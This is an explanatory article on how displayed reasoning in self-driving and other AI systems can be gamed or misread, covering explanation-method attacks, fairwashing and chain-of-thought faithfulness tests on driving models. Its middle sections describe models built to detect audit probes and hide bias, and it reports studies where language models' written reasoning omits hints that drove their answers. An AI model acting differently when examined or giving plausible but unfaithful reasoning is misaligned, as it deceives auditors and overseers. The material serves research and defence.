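# How displayed reasoning in autonomous systems can be gamed or misread, and what that means for safety-critical use

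## What assurances are and what it means to show reasoning

An algorithmic assurance is a feature that designers build into an autonomous system to help people trust it to the right degree. It can be a warning light, a confidence score, a visibly careful way of driving or a short explanation. Some assurances display reasoning, which means they present grounds for a decision in the form of a sentence, a highlighted patch of the camera image, a list of deciding factors or a stated plan. Interest in them has grown because neural networks now make many of the decisions in cars and other machines that can hurt people, and nobody can easily tell why a network made a decision by inspecting the network itself.

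When a car brakes and displays "slowing for the pedestrian" on its screen, a passenger will take the message as an assurance both that the pedestrian is the reason for the braking and that the car will in fact slow.

The promise about the reason is harder to specify. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) discusses a nearly identical case and distinguishes two readings. The causal reading is that the car would not have stopped if nobody had been crossing. The purposive reading is that the car would have run the pedestrians over if it had not stopped, which implies that the system computed the consequences and acted on them. The paper predicts that people who think of self-driving cars as agents may find the causal reading unsatisfying on its own.

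In a road test, researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional watched a car stop every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, published in September 2026, the car's planner (the neural network that picks its path) had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and an emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. Without the cyclist, the car would presumably have kept going, so the car as a whole did stop because of the cyclist. But the driver had the wrong idea of what to expect next time, since braking at the last moment leaves less room for error than planning for the cyclist from the start.

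The promise about the action can also fail by itself. A system could detect the pedestrian, produce the sentence and still plan a path that keeps its speed. This possibility matters for driving VLAs, which are models that take camera images and produce both text and a planned path.

### The trust cycle

The vocabulary for this subject comes largely from Israelsen and Ahmed's 2019 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right*. They define an assurance as any property or behaviour of an autonomous system that can raise or lower a user's trust. Algorithmic assurances are those that designers program specifically to bring that trust to the right level, which means lowering it if the system is about to perform badly.

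In their running example, an unmanned ground vehicle leads a convoy through a network of roads while a hostile pursuer, whose position nobody knows, tries to catch it. Sensors along the roads cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms. At each step the vehicle can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. Some routes help it locate the pursuer before it heads for the exit but take a long time, while others get it out quickly with little information about where the pursuer is. A human supervisor watches without detailed knowledge of the vehicle, but can question its actions, set it to drive more aggressively or conservatively, and pass on information about the pursuer.

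The cycle starts when the vehicle gives an assurance, such as its probability of escape, a flag on unexpected sensor data, or an explanation of a turn. The assurance affects the supervisor's trust, which Israelsen and Ahmed define as a psychological state in which a person, having considered something's characteristics, willingly depends on it or becomes vulnerable to it. In the convoy, trust is the supervisor's willingness to rely on the planning and sensor-processing software when the safety of the person under escort is at stake. The survey focuses on three things that an assurance can help the user judge: whether the system is competent, whether the user can predict it, and whether the present situation is normal for it.

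Trust then leads to what the survey calls trust-related behaviour. The supervisor approves or rejects the next move, or corrects the estimate of the pursuer's position. The vehicle acts, and its actions and any further reports give the supervisor new evidence, which starts the cycle again.

Too much or too little trust in a system can persist because the user's behaviour partly determines what evidence they get about it. A supervisor who switches the planner off learns nothing more about how well it plans, while one who approves every move without looking will learn of a fault only when it has consequences.

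Israelsen and Ahmed argue that a user who delegates a task is still a supervisor, who mainly needs to know whether the system can carry out the task as intended and cares less about exactly how. They are answering the objection that if people delegate a task to avoid its complexity, explaining the system's inner workings makes them deal with that complexity after all. If supervisors mainly need to know what the system can do, a display of reasoning is justified only when it helps them judge what the system will and won't manage.

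### Kinds of assurance, and what designers can expect of them

Engineers who verify and certify systems also use the word "assurance", for structured evidence that a system meets its specifications. Israelsen and Ahmed call these hard assurances. One example would be a formal proof, for a certifying authority, that the convoy's planner never leaves the mapped roads. Soft assurances are meant to affect the trust and behaviour of the people who use the system. The two categories can overlap when a formal method also informs ordinary users. The survey describes a robot that takes task instructions in structured everyday language and builds a controller guaranteed to satisfy them. If the instructions contradict each other, the robot reports which ones it cannot meet.

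Soft assurances differ in how much the system depends on them. An integral assurance is tied to the system's core functions, which would suffer without it. For example, the convoy vehicle might learn its escape policy by a method that avoids dangerous situations during learning, and a supervisor who has seen older models take risks would notice the more careful driving. A supplemental assurance, such as a speedometer reading on the supervisor's screen, could be removed without making the system work any worse. The survey arranges seven classes of assurance along this scale, from methods that align the system's goals with the user's down to raw readouts that the user has to interpret unaided.

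The scale matters because Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect the same results from integral and supplemental assurances. Designers build integral assurances to guarantee certain effects on the user as nearly as they can, while supplemental ones only encourage appropriate behaviour and depend much more on how a particular person responds. If a separate module writes the caption "slowing for the pedestrian", the caption is supplemental, because the car would drive exactly the same without it, even though it seems to show how the car makes decisions. Such a caption is also easy to add late in a project, whereas an integral assurance has to be part of the design from early on.

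An assurance can aim to adjust the user's feelings about the system or the user's actions. Many researchers speak of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. Israelsen and Ahmed would rather calibrate behaviour. Formal models of trust exist, but no instrument measures it directly, and people are inconsistent when they rate their own. The survey cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust that people reported, without a corresponding change in their behaviour. An observer can record reliance, which is what a user does with a system's output (accepting it, checking it, overriding it, switching the system off).

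A driving experiment points the same way. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a simulator that braked automatically for hazards. About a second before braking, it told some drivers what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both in one sentence, while a fourth group heard nothing. Drivers preferred the reason alone. Hearing both made them anxious, yet that group ran over the edge of the road least often, averaging about once per drive, compared with nearly three times for those who heard only "Car is braking". The evidence is thin, since five other measures of driving, including collisions, showed no significant effect. Even so, a team relying only on the questionnaire would have chosen to give the reason alone, while one that watched the steering would have chosen to give both.

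For reliance that goes wrong, the survey borrows three terms from Parasuraman and Riley's work on automation:

- Misuse is relying on the system too much. The convoy supervisor approves a route even though the vehicle has just reported sensor data that it cannot account for.
- Disuse is using it too little, for example by taking manual control while the planner is doing well.
- Abuse is applying it where it does not belong, such as sending the vehicle into a kind of terrain for which nobody designed it. The person who makes that choice may not be the person at the controls.

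Studies of single decisions often use the narrower terms "overreliance", which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and "underreliance", which means rejecting it when it is right.

### Ways of showing reasoning

An after-the-fact explanation, often called post-hoc, comes from a separate method that runs once a model has decided. The method might score each region of a camera image by its apparent influence on the decision, or generate a sentence that fits the action. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguish rationalizations, which justify a car's behaviour after the event, from introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. In their introspective version, the module that writes the sentences attends to the same parts of the image as the network that controls the car. But the module learned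 its wording from paid annotators, who watched nearly 7,000 dashcam videos, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what each driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are often an observer's rationalizations, and that no one can obtain a true record of what the controller was "thinking".

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is text that a model writes before or alongside its answer or action. It appears where a person's working would, which makes it look more trustworthy than an explanation written later but doesn't show whether the decision depended on it.

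Designers can also build a model whose workings people can read directly. Israelsen and Ahmed reserve the word "interpretable" for this case, where the user sees the process the system actually uses. If the convoy vehicle chooses its moves with a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, a supervisor surprised by a turn can look up the conditions that led to it. The supervisor may find that the vehicle was not equipped for the turn they would have preferred.

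CW-Net, the MIT and Motional system from the cyclist test, brings some of this readability to a neural network. It adds a stage in the middle of the planner that translates the network's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and it forces the last part of the planner to use those concepts when choosing a path. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) contrasts this with educated guesses made after the fact. Systems that are readable by design can still have a weakness that MIT News described in March 2026, called information leakage, in which a model built to decide through a fixed set of concepts also uses other learned information that the concepts do not show.

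### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define two terms that most later work relies on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

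People cannot tell the two properties apart by inspection. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and their performance would improve, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

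Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A common one is the intervention test, in which researchers change the input or the explanation and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. The Motional team ran a physical version when their car kept stopping near a traffic cone and the operator blamed the cone. Tomov reports that the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and that CW-Net's display pointed to the cause, a nonexistent stopped vehicle that the planner was registering. Such a test can mislead if it does not test the component that the explanation is about. In the cyclist case, removing the cyclist would have seemed to confirm the driver's mistaken belief, because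 the emergency brake would have had nothing to react to.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it departs from the model. They would ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task and range of inputs. For a car, that could mean accepting its captions in daylight traffic and discounting them in heavy rain. They would also test models labelled "inherently interpretable" in the same way as after-the-fact explanation methods, rather than take the label on trust.

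### Gaming and misreading

Displayed reasoning can mislead an operator if it is gamed or misread. Gaming means shaping the display to produce trust, regardless of the decision behind it. Misreading means drawing a wrong conclusion from the display, which can happen even when the display is entirely accurate.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the pressure to game displayed reasoning to incentives. People give explanations for many purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading, and trying to be plausible serves persuasion. When developers make plausibility a goal of the system, the displayed reasoning serves a different purpose from the one the user has in mind, even if nobody intends to deceive. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training language models on human ratings, a common practice, could work against faithful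 explanations. A design team that kept whichever caption scored best on a trust questionnaire would also be working against faithfulness.

People can misread displayed reasoning without any such pressure. "Car is braking" was true every time the simulator played it. Koo and colleagues think that drivers who heard only those words assumed the car was in charge and became passive, even about steering, which the car was not doing. Israelsen and Ahmed see a similar risk in readable models, since a user who understands only part of a model may act on the wrong part. They add that people take cues from features nobody designed as assurances, such as a robot's worn tyres or an alarming tool on its front. The safety driver in the cyclist test made this kind of mistake before consulting any explanation, by treating the stop as proof that the planner had taken the cyclist into account.

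Gaming and misreading need different fixes. People can detect gaming by comparing the displayed reasoning with the system's decisions over many cases, since a gamed explanation will sometimes be right by luck. Developers can then address it by changing how they build and train the system. If the display matches the decision and operators still misread it, a more faithful explanation won't help them, and the fix is to improve the display's wording and timing and the operators' training. A display can also be inaccurate without being gamed, because an explanation method can approximate the model poorly even when nobody's approval is at stake.

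## Why after-the-fact explanations can be made to say the wrong thing

Most after-the-fact explanation methods test how a model responds when its input changes. The explanation depends on which changed inputs the method tries. Popular methods try many that would never occur in use, and a model can behave differently on those than it does on the road.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that can explain any model because it needs only the model's outputs. To explain why a network reported a pedestrian in a camera image, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of patches and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a simple model that gives each patch a weight, so that adding up the weights of the visible patches roughly reproduces the network's output.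 The patches with the largest weights become the highlight. In symbols:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{arg\,min}}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the network, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches of $x$ were kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like $x$, so $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the network near $x$. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of patches $g$ can use. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the candidate with the lowest sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$.

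LIME can catch real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test cases. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. They also noted that the method has limits. Highlighting patches of an image cannot explain a model that labels a photo "retro" because of its sepia tone, and a linear fit may fail if the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained.

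SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the input features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output and its average output. Each feature's share is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

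$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that excludes feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $f_x(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in output from learning feature $i$ once $S$ is known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The exclamation marks are factorials, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$.

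Suppose a braking model has two inputs: whether the camera reports a pedestrian and whether the radar reports an obstacle. It brakes at 90% of full force if both report something, 60% for the camera alone, 10% for the radar alone and 0% for neither. An explanation that starts from "neither" can add the inputs in either order. If the camera comes first, it adds 60 percentage points and the radar adds the remaining 30. If the radar comes first, it adds 10 and the camera adds 80. Averaging the two orders gives the camera 70 and the radar 20, so a display would show the camera as the main reason for braking.

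Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. None of these conditions requires that the combinations actually occur.

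### Inputs that never occur on the road

In real traffic the camera and radar would nearly always agree, but the 60 and the 10 in the example come from cases where they disagree. If a developer swapped those two numbers, the car would brake exactly as before whenever the sensors agreed, but the credits would swap to 20 for the camera and 70 for the radar, and the display would now name the radar.

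SHAP's usual form creates such combinations because it fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, which Lundberg and Lee list as an optional simplification. LIME creates them by covering parts of a road image with grey patches, which no real road contains. This can distort an explanation even if nobody intends harm, because training fits a model to realistic data and leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely to chance. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that a developer can keep a model's outputs unchanged on realistic data while freely choosing their slopes in directions that lead away from that data. This is enough to manipulate explanations that measure slopes.

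Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest developer could hide a model's bias from these two explanation methods. They imagined a company seeking approval for a biased model from regulators who can query it and run LIME or SHAP on it. Both methods probe the model with sampled inputs that look so unlike real records that a developer can build a model that detects them. The model can then decide by race for real people and by something harmless when it is being probed, much as a car might run cleanly only during an emissions test.

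The experiment used three datasets and models that based every real decision on one sensitive feature. In the table, "misled" means the explanation ranked a harmless feature first instead of the sensitive one.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions matching the biased model in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
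| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | Racial makeup | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguised models fooled LIME while still making the biased decision every time. Fooling SHAP was harder. Up to a quarter of the decisions changed, and when the disguise used two harmless features instead of one, it removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running both is an easy precaution, though not a reliable one.

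The experiment used tables of personal and social data and deliberately crude models, and it did not try to disguise a driving system. But the attack depends on being able to tell sampled inputs from real ones, and camera images with patches missing are also easy to tell from intact ones. An engineer who finds a suspicious factor in a LIME list has good reason to investigate, but can learn little from a clean list if the model's supplier had a motive to hide something.

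### Highlights on camera images

A highlighted region on a camera image often comes from a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its apparent influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Other kinds clean up raw gradient maps, which look noisy.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Maps from the gradient and GradCAM methods changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same.

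In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They compare the methods that failed these tests with an edge detector, a standard image filter that produces strikingly similar pictures without a model or training data. Because a pedestrian has plenty of edges, a map of this kind could outline one neatly on a car's screen even if the planner had ignored the pedestrian.

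*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. In modified tasks, where each picture held several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test as well as plain gradients did. This weakens the case for banning any one method, but a team using a saliency map would still have to check it on its own model and on the kind of images the vehicle will encounter.

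Even a map that depends on the model can be unstable. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made invisibly small changes to 512 images without changing the network's labels. When the change was random noise, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes had a larger effect. In one picture that the network still correctly labelled as a trailer truck, the highlight moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

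In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made an image's explanation map match a target they chose. They gave a picture of a dog the map from a picture of a cat, and made another picture's map display the statement that the explanation had been manipulated. This worked for six explanation methods and changed no classifications.

Gradient maps can be manipulated because they can change sharply while the network's output stays the same. The output is like the height of a crumpled hillside, and the gradient map is like its slope. A person walking along a contour line stays at the same height, but the direction of the steepest slope can change within a step or two. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the map can change by no more than the greatest curvature of the contour multiplied by the distance walked along it. At the sharp kinks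 in ordinary networks, this bound places no useful limit on the change.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that each map in their experiment correctly showed how sensitive the network was at that exact input, and that the sensitivity itself changed abruptly. An operator who looks at a highlight probably wants to know something else, such as which object made the car brake. A gradient map can accurately measure sensitivity and still mislead someone who reads it as an explanation of the braking. Rudin's 2018 critique of black-box models, discussed below, includes two maps of the same picture, one marking the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute. They look essentially the same because such maps show which parts of a picture the network uses but not how it uses them.

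### Choosing the explanation that looks best

A company can also mislead people without disguising its model, by choosing which explanation to show them. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They start from an unfair model and search for simple rule lists that reproduce most of its decisions but look fairer. A company could then show an auditor the list that suits it best as an account of how the model works.

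Unfairness here means the gap between two groups in how often a model predicts the favourable outcome. For a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.13. The search found a rule list with a gap of 0.058 that agreed with the model on 91% of cases. For a model predicting reoffending, the gap was 0.17 and the rule list's was 0.080, but the two agreed on only 75% of cases, which a careful auditor might question.

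Explaining one decision at a time made this much easier. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, in parts of the data where it treated women worse. For every one of them, the search found a rule list that gave the same rejection but showed no gap between men and women among similar people. A woman who asks why the model rejected her cannot tell that the company picked her explanation from many.

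Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that their rule lists fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were made for, which suggested a way to detect fairwashing. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that fairwashed explanations can carry over to later decisions and to other models, and concluded that detection will be difficult. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model.

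A company can mislead people simply by choosing which true explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, and leave out that they would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. A carmaker explaining a collision could make a similar choice if several lists of factors fitted the car's braking about equally well.

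### What feature scores cannot settle

An honest developer using a standard method still faces a limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered a user who reads a feature's score to learn how the model responds to changes in that feature near the case at hand. For a car, the question might be whether it would brake harder if the pedestrian were half a metre closer. Their main theorem assumes four things:

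- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference inputs, called the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.
- Part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. An all-black reference image would normally satisfy this.
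- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

SHAP meets the first two conditions, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for images that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The theorem concerns the user's sensitivity (how reliably they detect a behaviour that is present) and specificity (how reliably they recognise that it is absent), both judged on the least favourable model. Under the four assumptions,

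$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 50% on both, and always answering "yes" scores 100% and 0%. No way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than these guesses. The proof shows how to build a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen score, by changing how the model behaves further away. Swapping the 60 and the 10 in the braking example worked the same way. So a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature is irrelevant.

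Real models are not chosen to be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution scores showed which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image results are weaker evidence against driving displays than they may seem, because the test used small standard images and scored single pixels, while a display highlights whole regions.

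Despite the theorem, most methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A developer can also always skip the scores and run the model on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten features, and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a relevant dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. That many runs is practical in testing before release but hardly in the second before a car brakes, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This approach is a form of intervention test, and it requires the developer to decide in advance what they want to know.

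*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for rankings of correlated features, like the camera and radar signals. Two equally accurate models can rank such features in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once, where complete means that it places every feature above or below every other. If a manufacturer retrains its planner, the stated main reason for braking might change even though the car drives the same way.

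### Defences, and models that need no separate explanation

In Slack and colleagues' experiments, LIME and SHAP both ranked race first again when the disguised model could not distinguish sampled inputs from real records, so more realistic samples should make the attack harder. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to foil the same attacks. But realistic samples can reveal less about the model. If the camera and radar always agree in realistic data, no realistic sample can show which of them the model uses, and an engineer may want to know that in case one sensor fails.

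For saliency maps, Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing the network's kinks when computing the explanation, which lowers the curvature and so limits how much a map can change. In their tests, this recovered the original maps and needed only one forward and one backward pass. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed method directly, but they found this substantially harder.

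Reviewers in 2026 still considered the problem unsolved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both the image attacks and the attack on LIME and SHAP among the known limits of these methods, and attributes the second attack to the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP use to query a model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* concludes that the fairwashing proofs limit what any after-the-fact method can guarantee, though audits using such methods can still be useful.

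Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prefers to avoid the problem by building models that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even when an explanation predicts the same outcome as the model, it can give the wrong reason. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history may never use race, but both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on whether the person is black could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well.

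Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate when the data come in meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and fixing the data improved accuracy significantly.

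Her argument is strongest for data in tables and weaker for camera images, where she grants that deep learning has brought major gains. She believes designers can still build some forms of readability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her point about the 90% explanation also proves less than it seems to. The LIME list that exposed the newsgroup classifier did not have to be right everywhere to be useful, because a developer hunting for faults can check each lead, although an operator with a second to react cannot. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by several dozen researchers. They accept after-the-fact explanation tools for jobs like debugging, but they want experts to establish trust by verifying a system's outputs, and they favour models that are readable from the start.

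Jacovi and Goldberg argued that readable models need testing too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test from Adebayo and colleagues to an image classifier designed to produce maps of the patches it uses. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, which is evidence that they depend on what the model has learned.

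## Whether a driving model's stated reasons produce its actions

The reasons a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model gives may have no influence on the path it produces, even though the model writes them itself before producing the path rather than afterward. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in self-driving for Nvidia. They consider the link to action the main weakness of reasoning in words, and they warn that a trace can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

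In 2025 and 2026, four research groups changed the text of driving models' stated reasons to test whether it influences the models' actions. For one model, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, the results range from no influence to enough to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian.

### From camera images to a path

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens so far. A driving VLA turns camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens as well. It then produces a reasoning trace and a path, which Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe as two steps:

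$$c \sim p(c \mid I, e, g), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, I, e, g)$$

Here $I$ is the camera images, $e$ is the car's recent motion, and $g$ is any other text input, such as a route instruction. The trace is $c$, and the path $a$ is a list of future positions. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the item on the left from a probability distribution that depends on the items to the right of the bar. The path can depend on the trace, but it can also depend directly on the trace's inputs. So a model could learn to plan from the images and motion alone and still write a trace every time.

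In AutoVLA, one network generates both the reasoning text and the driving path. After the reasoning, it generates tokens from a fixed set that represent short physical movements, much as it would continue a sentence. Any edit to the reasoning therefore changes the input the network uses to generate the path.

ORION takes more steps to get from text to path. Its language model answers three questions in writing: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. In a fourth round, it processes the images and its answers together and condenses them into an internal vector called a planning token. A separate planner turns this token into a path without receiving the written answers.

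Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a second, smaller network called the action expert then produces the path. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into 64 pairs of numbers, giving an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) for each tenth of a second. Standard equations of motion convert these into positions. At each refinement step, the action expert can use the internal signals that the language model stored while processing the images, the car's motion and the sentence.

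The design of some driving VLAs gives the generated reasoning no way to affect the car's actions. Manalu and colleagues excluded one such model, OmniDrive, from their tests because its planner does not use the reasoning.

The traces that Alpamayo learned from are another reason for doubt. Human annotators, and GPT-5 on a larger scale, reviewed recordings of real driving and wrote down each decision with its causes. They took the causes from the two seconds before the decision and used the next six seconds to see what the car did. As with the dashcam descriptions that Kim and colleagues collected, an observer supplied the reasons for someone else's driving. A model can learn to imitate both the written reasons and the recorded paths without using the reasons to produce the paths. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a later training stage that rewards consistency between the two, and *Do Vision-Language-Action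 Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes similar rewards. Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested did not go through this stage, while its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, did.

### Tests borrowed from language models

Researchers first developed tests of stated reasons on question-answering language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "A". Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

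In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) adapted the planted-bias test to use hints. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful trace should have mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates describe an older generation.

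A hint test detects causes that the trace leaves out, while editing the trace shows whether the trace has any effect. A car's display could name a pedestrian when the planner was responding to the brake lights ahead, or name the right cause in a sentence that the planner never used.

In an intervention test on a driving VLA, researchers replace the reasoning trace and hold the scene fixed. The result is harder to judge than a switch from answer A to answer B, because a path can shift by a few centimetres for incidental reasons. Researchers need to decide how much movement counts as a change and separate the effect of new meaning from the effect of new wording.

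### Driving well without the reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) assembled about 50,000 driving scenes with reasoning traces and trained versions of the same model with different parts missing. Besides images, the full model received text giving the car's current state, recent positions and route. They scored each version on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The open-loop score compares the planned path with what the human driver did, while the closed-loop score measures how the car performs when the plan moves it in a simulation. The scores below are out of 100, for plans three seconds long.

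| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees images, reads motion and route text, writes a trace | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without a trace | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Reads motion and route text only, with no images and no trace | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Sees images and writes a trace, with no motion or route text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

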